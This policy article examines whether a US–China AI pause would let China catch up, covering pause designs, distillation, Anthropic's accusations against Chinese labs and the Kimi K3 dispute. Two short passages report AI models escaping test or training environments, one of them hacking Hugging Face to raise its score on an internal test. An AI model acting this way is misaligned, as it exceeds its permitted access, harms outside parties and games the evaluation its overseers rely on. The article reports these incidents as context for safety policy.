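# Would a US–China AI pause help China catch up?

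## What a pause would stop and how a follower learns

A US–China AI pause would be an agreement between the two countries to stop training AI models more powerful than existing ones. Its supporters fear that developers will lose control of AI systems, or that criminals and governments will misuse them, before anyone knows how to make them safe. A pause would give researchers time to work on that. The usual objection is that China might use the time to catch up, because American companies build the most capable models and Chinese companies follow some months behind. No such pause is in force as of December 2026, so any account of its effects is a forecast.

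In this debate, the frontier means the most capable models at a given time, released or not. A fast follower is a developer that reproduces the leader's advances soon after they appear.

### How a frontier model is made

Work on a new model starts with experiments. Researchers test ideas, such as a different mix of training data or a new way of passing information through the network, on models small enough to train in hours or days. Most ideas fail. Researchers use the ones that keep working on larger test models to build the next large model.

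Pretraining applies that recipe at full scale. The model begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Software feeds it trillions of fragments of text and adjusts the parameters each time so that the network gets a little better at predicting the next fragment. A single run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but is poor at finishing tasks, and reinforcement learning improves this. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and programming jobs, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good grades. In practice the stages overlap. Developers run experiments throughout and can add more reinforcement learning long after pretraining has ended.

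All this takes compute, methods, data and skilled people. Compute is the computing power that goes into training, testing or running models, and engineers often count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient of a frontier model and credits democracies with a substantial lead in it, partly because of American export controls on chips. (Anthropic supports those controls.)

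Methods matter because they determine how far a given amount of compute goes. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency, and they multiply the two to get a single measure of how far a developer can get:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

A lab with a third as many chips as its rival has the same effective compute if its methods are three times as efficient. So a developer can increase its effective compute by getting more chips or by improving its methods, and a rule that limits only chips still allows the second.

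### Cap, freeze and pacing

People use "pause" for arrangements that would affect a follower very differently. As an invented example, suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a capability scale, the follower's scores 80, and each side normally gains 2 points a month.

A cap sets the same limit for everyone. If the two countries set it at 100, the leader stops at once, while the follower may keep advancing for ten months until it catches up.

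A freeze holds each developer at its current level of capability. If the leader is at 100 and the follower at 80, the 20-point gap lasts as long as the agreement does.

Pacing slows development without stopping it. If both sides slow from 2 points a month to 1, after a year they are at 112 and 92, still 20 points apart. If only the leader slows down, the follower catches up in 20 months.

Much of the disagreement about China depends on whether a speaker has a cap or a freeze in mind. A cap would allow the follower to catch up, while a freeze would prohibit it, leaving the worry that the follower could do so in secret. That prohibition makes a freeze look better to Washington, but it would also make a freeze harder to negotiate, since Beijing would have to accept second place for as long as the agreement ran. A freeze would also need a separate limit for every developer, whereas a cap needs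 only one limit for all of them.

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology writer Siegler (2026) compared August 2026, when several American labs were holding models back, to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. This works more like a cap than a freeze, because every driver keeps their place but the cars behind catch up, and a half-minute lead soon nearly disappears. Formula 1 also has a "virtual" safety car, which slows every driver by about the same amount and leaves the gaps roughly as they were. Pacing by both countries at once would resemble the virtual safety car.

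The effect of a pause also depends on which stage of the work stops. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's parameters against theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, ran the delay through a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI development might unfold. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later, because the company's research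 had continued in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The simulation rests on many guesses, and its makers want a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does. Still, it is plausible that a lab would keep making progress if it stopped its large training runs but continued its experiments.

The effect of a pause also depends on who stops. A mutual halt limits both countries, but if the United States halts alone, Chinese developers may pass the American level. With the invented numbers, the follower draws level after ten months in either case, if the mutual halt is a cap at 100. If only the United States halts, the follower would reach 104 by the end of the first year. All of this assumes that the follower keeps gaining 2 points a month with nobody ahead of it to learn from, and the two sides of the argument disagree about whether it would.

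Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to try very hard for an international deal. American labs would start again only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland reasons that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

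### How a follower learns

A developer that is behind has four main ways to close the distance:

- Papers: researchers publish their methods, and anyone with the skill and the chips can apply them.
- Open-weight models: some developers put a model's trained parameters online, where a follower can download them, run them and train them further.
- Distillation: the follower collects the outputs of another, usually stronger, model and trains its own model on them.
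- Its own efficiency research: the follower's staff run experiments to get more capability out of the compute they have.

Through papers, open models and distillation, a follower learns from work others have done. If the leader pauses, the follower can still learn from existing work, but the leader adds nothing more advanced. The follower's own research doesn't depend on a leader in the same way, though it does require chips and people.

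Two of these routes were already in dispute before anyone had agreed to a pause. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies backed a public letter in favour of open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign it. The software developer Willison (2026) recorded the company's reply three days later. In it, Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" but said that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models.

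### Proposals since 2023

The best-known call for a halt, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed it, but no government imposed a moratorium.

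The letter in effect proposed a cap at the level of GPT-4, although it did not distinguish between leaders and followers. Labs with weaker models, which then included every lab in China, could have kept training up to that level. The signatories also said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general, so research into methods would have continued.

Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, reported on a later open letter, from October 2025, whose signatories wanted to ban the development of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Leader and follower could both keep improving their AI as long as they stayed short of superintelligence,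 so until they reached that limit, the ban by itself would do little to change the gap between them.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026), and more than 1,300 within a week. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories were concerned that AI might soon automate AI research and so speed up its own development so much that no one could understand or control the results. Days before the statement, an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better score on an internal test.

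The signatories asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, considered this distinction essential to getting so many of them to sign. The letter still drew an immediate objection about China. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in The Next Web, asked why China should hold back just because American labs did. The signatories had partly conceded this point, since their letter describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

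In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that pausing had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful ones go wrong, but that an extra year or two would now be very valuable. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed first giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each frontier company, then setting common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be verified. He expected coordinated pacing to leave the American lead intact.

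In the sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects halts more bluntly, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also goes further on law, proposing legislation that would, among other things, keep a new frontier model from improving its successors for a set period. He would combine safety talks with China with continued export controls, so China would remain short of chips while the United States slowed down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei's answer to the China objection, that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This answer assumes that the advantage is large enough and would survive a slowdown, both of which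 are empirical questions.

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

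Altman and Brockman were not asking for a general halt, and wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their scheme is closest to a cap that rises in steps, and it could affect a follower as a cap would. A leader that reaches a limit must wait until it has shown that its safeguards are adequate, and a lab behind it may use that time to narrow the gap. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind. OpenAI says that it has already lost ground to competitors through caution, because in September it suspended both the training and the testing of its strongest models after an AI agent got out of its sealed-off training environment.

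The two governments have taken smaller steps, none of which limits what a developer in either country may train. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

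## The case that a pause helps the trailing side most

The most common objection to proposals for a pause is that it would benefit whichever side is behind. Fortune (2026), reporting on the July statement by AI company employees, called it a "long held belief" that pausing would give China an advantage. Most politicians who repeat this objection do not explain how the advantage would arise, but there is a reasonable argument for it.

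### The argument step by step

American labs are some months ahead of Chinese labs, and they hold that lead only while they keep advancing. In the hypothetical example of a leader at 100 and a follower at 80, the leader is still ahead after ten months only because it has gained another 20 points.

A halt removes those 20 points of new progress only if it stops the leader's research as well as its largest training runs. If American researchers are allowed to keep improving their methods, the leader will still advance, though perhaps more slowly.

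The argument also requires that the follower can keep advancing, which depends on the kind of pause. If only the United States pauses, Chinese labs face no limit. In *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, Hajdari (2026) saw no sign as of July 2026 that Beijing wanted one. A cap also leaves Chinese labs room to catch up, but under a freeze they could advance only if China cheated.

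Anthropic warned in its June 2026 report *When AI Builds Itself* that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Goldstein (2026) quotes both lines in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* and complains that Anthropic's discussion of the problem never mentions China, which Goldstein thinks is unlikely to cooperate.

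Following also takes fewer resources than leading. A follower knows from the start that a result is possible and often knows roughly how the leader got it, so it wastes less effort on ideas that fail. OpenAI did not publish the full method behind o1, the model that showed in September 2024 how much models gain from reasoning at length before answering, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months later. Distillation and open-weight models save the follower further work. The gap would close even without this help if the follower kept working at its usual speed, as it does in the example. Copying shortens the time needed to catch up and makes catching up feasible for a developer with less money and fewer chips.

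However, copying can only bring Chinese labs up to the level at which American labs stopped. To go further, they would have to make the next discoveries themselves. The argument therefore supports the fear that China would catch up more than the fear that it would pull ahead. China could openly pull ahead only if the United States paused alone and Chinese labs proved able to lead.

### Latecomers in economic history

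Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, made the same point about industrialisation in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). He argued that countries that industrialised late had "advantages of backwardness". Britain had developed its factories over generations of trial and error, but Germany and later Russia could bring in up-to-date machinery at once, skip some intermediate stages and grow faster than Britain had. Gerschenkron expected countries that were further behind to grow faster once their industrialisation took off, because they had more to borrow.

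He thought that borrowing technology took a great deal of capital, which large banks supplied in Germany and the state supplied in Russia. A Chinese AI lab likewise needs chips and skilled staff before it can use an American idea.

In *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986), Moses Abramovitz called catch-up self-limiting because a country has less left to borrow as it nears the leader, so more of its growth must come from its own inventions. Partly for this reason, Japan's economic growth slowed from roughly 10 percent a year in the 1960s to about 4 percent in the 1980s.

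If AI follows the same pattern, a follower would gain most in the first months of a pause and then slow down. If it closed a tenth of the remaining gap each month instead of gaining a fixed 2 points, it would still be about 7 points behind after ten months. The comparison with factories is loose, though, because engineers needed years to build a steel mill from a foreign design, whereas anyone with enough chips can run a downloaded model the same day. This slowdown therefore probably matters more for know-how than for the models themselves.

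### Who makes the argument

The objection became central to American politics in September 2026. Amodei had just called for pacing, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, was under pressure to recall the House and pass a law on AI safeguards, but he refused. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN on 13 September (ChinaTechNews, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). On NBC the same day, he accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge would threaten national security (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

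Johnson was talking about Congress imposing a halt on American companies, which is the case where the catch-up argument is strongest. He did not say how China would gain. If "overlap" meant that China would overtake the United States, he was also making the claim that copying supports least. Speaker Johnson's office (2026) had warned more generally in March that the window for American leadership in AI "will not stay open indefinitely".

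Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has mostly spoken about what is at stake. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). These remarks show why he wants the United States to keep its lead, but not whether a pause would make it lose that lead.

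Bessent came closer to describing a mechanism in testimony to Congress on 15 September. He claimed that Chinese firms distill American companies' closed models, and concluded that America should develop more open-source AI (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Someone worried chiefly about copying might hesitate over that remedy, since Chinese labs can download an American open model as easily as anyone else.

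Both men also said that the companies were free to slow down voluntarily. "If they want to slow it down, they should," Johnson told reporters. Bessent told CNBC that the labs "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). But a voluntary pause would give Chinese labs as much time as a mandatory one of the same length. Their position is consistent if they expect American companies to speed up again as soon as China gets close, which a law might prevent. Otherwise, they object to government orders more than to slowing down.

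MeriTalk reported that President Trump wrote in November 2025 that China "will easily catch us in the AI race", while arguing for a single federal standard in place of separate state laws. He blamed the burden of 50 sets of rules, which is a different mechanism from a follower copying a leader that has stopped.

Anthropic has come closer to stating the whole argument, though in separate documents. Its June report said that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in the newspaper Dawn). The report also warned that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Should AI companies pause frontier AI development to assess risk*, 2026). Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, makes the claim about copying. It says Chinese labs are close behind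 partly because of their talent and partly because of loopholes in export controls and "large-scale distillation attacks" on American models. Anthropic sells the kind of model it accuses those labs of copying, so it has a commercial interest in a crackdown.

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. He worries about China even under his own, milder plan. According to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, he told CBS News in September that the "toughest dilemma" would arise if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down as well.

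Some objections to a pause do not bear on whether it would narrow the gap between the US and China. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) doubted that the world could ever establish a global pause that achieved its supporters' goals. Belrose would have opposed one anyway, arguing that the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. Belrose also predicted that alignment research would stall during a pause, because researchers would have no new evidence to rule out plausible but false theories.

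Some Chinese commentators suspect that a pause would protect the leader. In the state-run newspaper Global Times, Qi reported the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua's view that American companies want their rivals to slow down because their own lead is getting harder to keep. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) cites an American analyst, Holger Mueller, who wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition to keep its own position. Johnson and the Chinese critics could both be right, because they have different kinds of halt in mind. He fears that Americans will stop while Chinese labs continue, and the critics fear an agreement that would keep China in second place.

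### Alexander on China's "fast follow" plan

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) describes the follower's strategy in more detail. Alexander says some observers call China's approach "fast follow". By his account, China is trying to catch up in chip production and expects this to take about ten years. Until then it accepts weaker models, but it hopes to keep the gap to one or two years, instead of four or five, by smuggling chips and stealing American advances. Meanwhile it would deploy AI faster than the United States does, in robots, drones and missile targeting. A weaker model in wide use might then be worth more than a stronger one that only answers questions from a data centre.

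Alexander says he drew this picture mostly from personal conversations, though he notes the analysts Nathan Barnard and Dean Ball reached similar conclusions. It is best read as an informed guess about Beijing's thinking. If it is right, a cap would suit China, because the gap in models would shrink with less need for smuggling or theft while Chinese companies kept building chip factories and putting AI to use.

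Alexander himself was arguing that safety rules would reduce America's lead very little. He starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. The bills he had in mind, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would make the largest companies publish safety policies and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. He puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and allows $25 million for a company to do the same work. He guesses that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth to the cost.

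People at AI labs told him that the real figure, including staff time and delay, was more like 1 percent, and he adds another 1 percent for the next round of rules. Together, these would reduce the tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. For comparison, he cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that selling advanced chips to China would reduce the advantage to about twofold. He concludes that people who worry about the race should worry much more about chip exports than about safety rules.

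This argument answers people who object to testing and disclosure because of China, but it doesn't apply to a pause, which would stop new frontier training rather than make it 1 or 2 percent more expensive. If Chinese labs kept up their usual pace, a one-year American halt would erase half to all of the lead that Alexander describes. In *Pause For Thought*, an earlier survey of the debate, he called the chance for "bad actors (eg China)" to catch up the biggest disadvantage of a long pause. He also discussed a proposal for a "surgical pause", a short halt just before AI becomes dangerous, when alignment researchers would have the most advanced systems to study.

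Alexander points out that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. He quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which asks for an enforceable treaty that China would also sign. In his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the pro-pause character proposes that the two countries agree in advance on a red line that would start a pause and safety conditions that would end it.

Even a mutual halt that froze every model would leave much of the "fast follow" plan intact. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that China could use the time to catch up unless the pause also stopped chip production, chip factory construction and chipmaking research. When the halt ended, Chinese labs might be as far behind in models as before but have many more chips to close the gap with. American chip designers and their suppliers would also keep improving during the pause, so China would benefit only if its own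 industry gained on theirs.

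## The case that the follower slows when the leader does

The catch-up argument assumes that Chinese labs would keep advancing after American labs stopped. But many people who make this argument also complain that Chinese labs owe their progress to copying American models. If copying matters as much as they think, Chinese labs would slow down during an American halt because they would have no new American models to copy.

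*America First*, a piece in the newsletter mtslive, came out in mid-2026, around the time of the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. It argued that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models alone might slow AI everywhere, without a treaty. Even if Chinese labs are racing to keep up, they might be unable to take the lead once the models they learn from stop improving.

mtslive had slower public releases in mind more than a halt in research. American labs could hold new capabilities back while their private work continued at nearly the usual speed, which would protect their lead and give their rivals less to copy. This would do less for safety than a real pause, because a model can cause harm before its developer releases it. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face in July did so during an internal test.

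mtslive describes all this as speculation based mostly on "a few interesting tweets", and would like someone to measure how much of each non-American release derives from public American models. If the proportion is high, the United States could achieve nearly as much by acting alone as through a global agreement, and much sooner.

### Homegrown and US-derived capabilities

tilmanr and Schaeffer (December 2026) divided the sources of Chinese progress along similar lines in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. Homegrown capabilities come from China's own compute, talent and data. US-derived capabilities come from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers who return from American labs, and Chinese engineers' use of American models. Chinese labs also buy reinforcement-learning environments, sets of practice tasks with automatic grading. tilmanr and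 Schaeffer think the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, which today's gap in months doesn't answer.

Most of what China's AI developers get from the United States would still be available during a halt in training. Smugglers could still bring in American chips, and better ones each year if chip companies kept improving them. American coding assistants would remain as useful to Chinese engineers as they were on the day of the halt. Returning researchers would still bring home what they knew, including new methods if American labs kept experimenting on small models. So even if a Chinese model relied heavily on American help, China might not slow much when the United States did.

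Distillation is more vulnerable, because a follower can learn only so much from a teacher model that has stopped improving. tilmanr and Schaeffer instead single it out because it plausibly matters a lot and is comparatively easy to address.

### What is left to learn after a halt

If American labs halted, they would stop producing new work for Chinese labs to learn from. Chinese labs would still have a backlog of earlier American work to absorb, such as models they can still query and methods they have not yet tried, so they would slow only as they worked through it.

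In the earlier invented example, the leader halts alone at 100, while the follower is at 80 and normally gains 2 points a month. Suppose the homegrown part of those 2 points stays constant, while the part that comes from the leader shrinks in proportion as the gap closes.

| Homegrown part of the usual 2 points a month | Follower after 10 months | Follower after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 100 | 128 |
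| 1 point | 96 | 110 |
| none | 93 | 98 |

A wholly dependent follower is only 7 points behind a wholly independent one after ten months, but 30 points behind after two years. A half-dependent follower draws level with the leader in the fourteenth month instead of the tenth, and then advances at half its old speed. If anything like this holds in reality, a halt of several months would narrow the gap however much China relies on copying the leader. That reliance matters much more for a halt that lasts years, and for whether China would overtake the US.

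The real backlog might run down faster or slower than this. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from the American think tank SCSP, the Chinese lab MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Labs that work this quickly leave little to learn from the newest model. But a weak student model cannot absorb everything at once, and a lab can query the same teacher model again after training a better student. American labs could also add to the backlog during a pause by releasing models they had trained before it.

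The later figures in the table also assume that China's homegrown progress wouldn't slow if it had nobody to follow. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *On Kimi K3*. Like Alexander, Mowshowitz thinks China is following on purpose, and guesses that taking the lead would be a "huge, difficult and expensive transition" that would take a while even if America paused.

### How training on a rival's outputs works

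To distill a rival's model, a developer collects a large set of questions and tasks, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher), and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It filters out bad answers, for instance by checking mathematical results or running code. Then it trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved answers fragment by fragment, much as pretraining teaches a model to predict ordinary text. The student picks up some of the teacher's ways of breaking down a problem or using a tool, and the developer avoids much of the trial and error that produced them.

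A developer can also use a rival's model as a judge. The developer's own model generates several answers to each question, the rival's model picks the best, and the developer trains its model on that one. Because all the text in the training data comes from the developer's own model, this method probably leaves fewer traces than copying the rival's answers.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe using US models to train Chinese ones. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to a lab that is short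 of chips because the lab can pay for an expensive answer once and keep using it. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by whoever is ahead, which is the dependence mtslive hopes for.

### Anthropic's allegations

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American labs routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. But Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's outputs without permission, and it does not offer Claude in China. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's capabilities (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it accused Alibaba, whose Qwen lab builds its models, of a larger campaign. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation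 campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had taken this accusation to US senators.

SCSP collected the figures for each firm. For the three firms named in February, Anthropic's count of accounts is a combined total.

| Firm | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Alleged fraudulent accounts | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | about 24,000 for all three firms | February 2026 |
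| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | (included above) | February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | (included above) | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | June 2026 |

SCSP notes that these are Anthropic's own counts, which nobody has independently verified. They are also minimums and cover different periods. Many of the requests came through "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide a customer's location. SCSP cautions that customers who use them are not necessarily distilling anything.

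In September, Anthropic expanded its accusations to seven Chinese labs, including Zhipu and Xiaomi, and attributed 151 million exchanges with Claude to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Some of the labs had allegedly passed their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, or bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. The same month, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms of extracting billions of fragments of text from American models. The agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy (Caixin Global, 2026).

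None of the three firms accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba had not answered the Global Times when the newspaper reported on the June accusation. For that article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) interviewed Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. In July, Chinese officials also defended distillation to American officials as a standard technique, AsiaOne reported. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific.

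Even if every count is accurate, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the labs gained. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were about as long, its 150,000 would have yielded a little over 1 billion tokens. Developers have distilled a strong reasoning model with around 4 billion tokens. So Claude could have been a major source of training data for MiniMax and a minor one for DeepSeek, unless DeepSeek had other channels that Anthropic did not detect.

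### How much compute distillation saves

In the best-documented case of distillation, DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 as the teacher and several much smaller Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba as students. Epoch AI lists the models' scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
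| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each fragment of text. R1's full network is many times larger than 37 billion, so even the largest student is a much smaller model.)

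The 14-billion-parameter student came within four points of its teacher, R1, on MATH and within about ten on AIME. However, every student scored below R1 on every test, and the smallest lost most of R1's ability on the harder ones. This supports the idea that distillation helps a follower get closer to the leader but not overtake it.

Epoch AI used results like these to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Without a teacher, a developer would have needed several times more pretraining compute to reach the same GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times more to reach the same MATH scores. Epoch AI distrusts such large savings because they vary so much between tests and because a developer can tune a distilled model to a few benchmarks. It also looked for broader evidence. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training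 text, though distillation was only one part of its recipe. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, a plausibly much smaller model that OpenAI made by distillation, preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given broad level of ability several-fold. That is probably not enough to offset the roughly tenfold compute advantage that Epoch AI attributes to the frontier labs.

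The estimate also gives a rough idea of how much help Chinese labs would lose in a halt. Suppose distillation lets a Chinese lab match a stronger American model with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise need. Once the lab catches up, it loses that saving, and its next step takes four times as much compute as it is used to. A lab with a growing supply of chips could still take that step, but it would need more time.

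### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights within days. K3 scored near the best American models on several benchmarks, and the news site Axios declared that China had erased America's lead. Others suspected that Moonshot had taken much of K3's ability from Claude.

There were several signs of this, most of which Mowshowitz collected. One user found that K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. Others noticed that its reasoning followed the same pattern as Claude's, including ending with decisions about formatting. The researcher Jan Betley reported that Claude gives a lower probability that the AI bubble will burst when the question is about investing in Anthropic, and that K3 did the same, although Anthropic is Moonshot's competitor.

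Claude's writing is common on the public web, so a model could pick up some of these habits without its developer intending it. Together, the habits still make deliberate distillation likely, and Mowshowitz has no doubt that it happened. But they show only that K3 learned from text Claude wrote, and a model can pick up another's name and mannerisms without gaining much ability.

Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, estimated how much different factors contributed to the gains of Moonshot's K3. Leech attributed 15 percent to distillation from Claude: 3 points for imitating its answers, 5 for having American models grade data that Moonshot had generated, and 7 for having them pick the best of K3's own attempts. Another 65 percent went to things that raise scores more than real ability, such as training for the benchmarks, shallow learning of common tasks, and cheating on the tests. Leech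 split the remaining 20 percent evenly between new ideas that American labs did not have and real improvement on unfamiliar problems.

The 15 percent is a share of K3's "outsized benchmark gains", the part of its performance that seemed surprisingly good, not of everything K3 can do. Leech's figures are guesses. mtslive quoted them to support the idea that slowing American models would slow Chinese ones, but admitted not knowing how confident Leech was. The figures support that idea rather weakly, since Leech credited benchmark-chasing and related practices with more than four times as much of the gains as distillation.

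Leech's critics thought the list underrated Moonshot. Leech had given one of its designs no credit, reasoning that it saved chips without making the model more capable. The commenter Max Limelihood replied that saving chips does make models more capable, and Mowshowitz agreed, because a lab can use the saved chips for a larger model. Moonshot says its new designs and better training recipes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning compute into ability. Another commenter, Teortaxes, objected to Leech's view that Moonshot lacked the compute to speed up its research with AI, arguing that talented researchers matter there too. Teortaxes also wondered whether American labs had weaker people, which Mowshowitz did not find credible.

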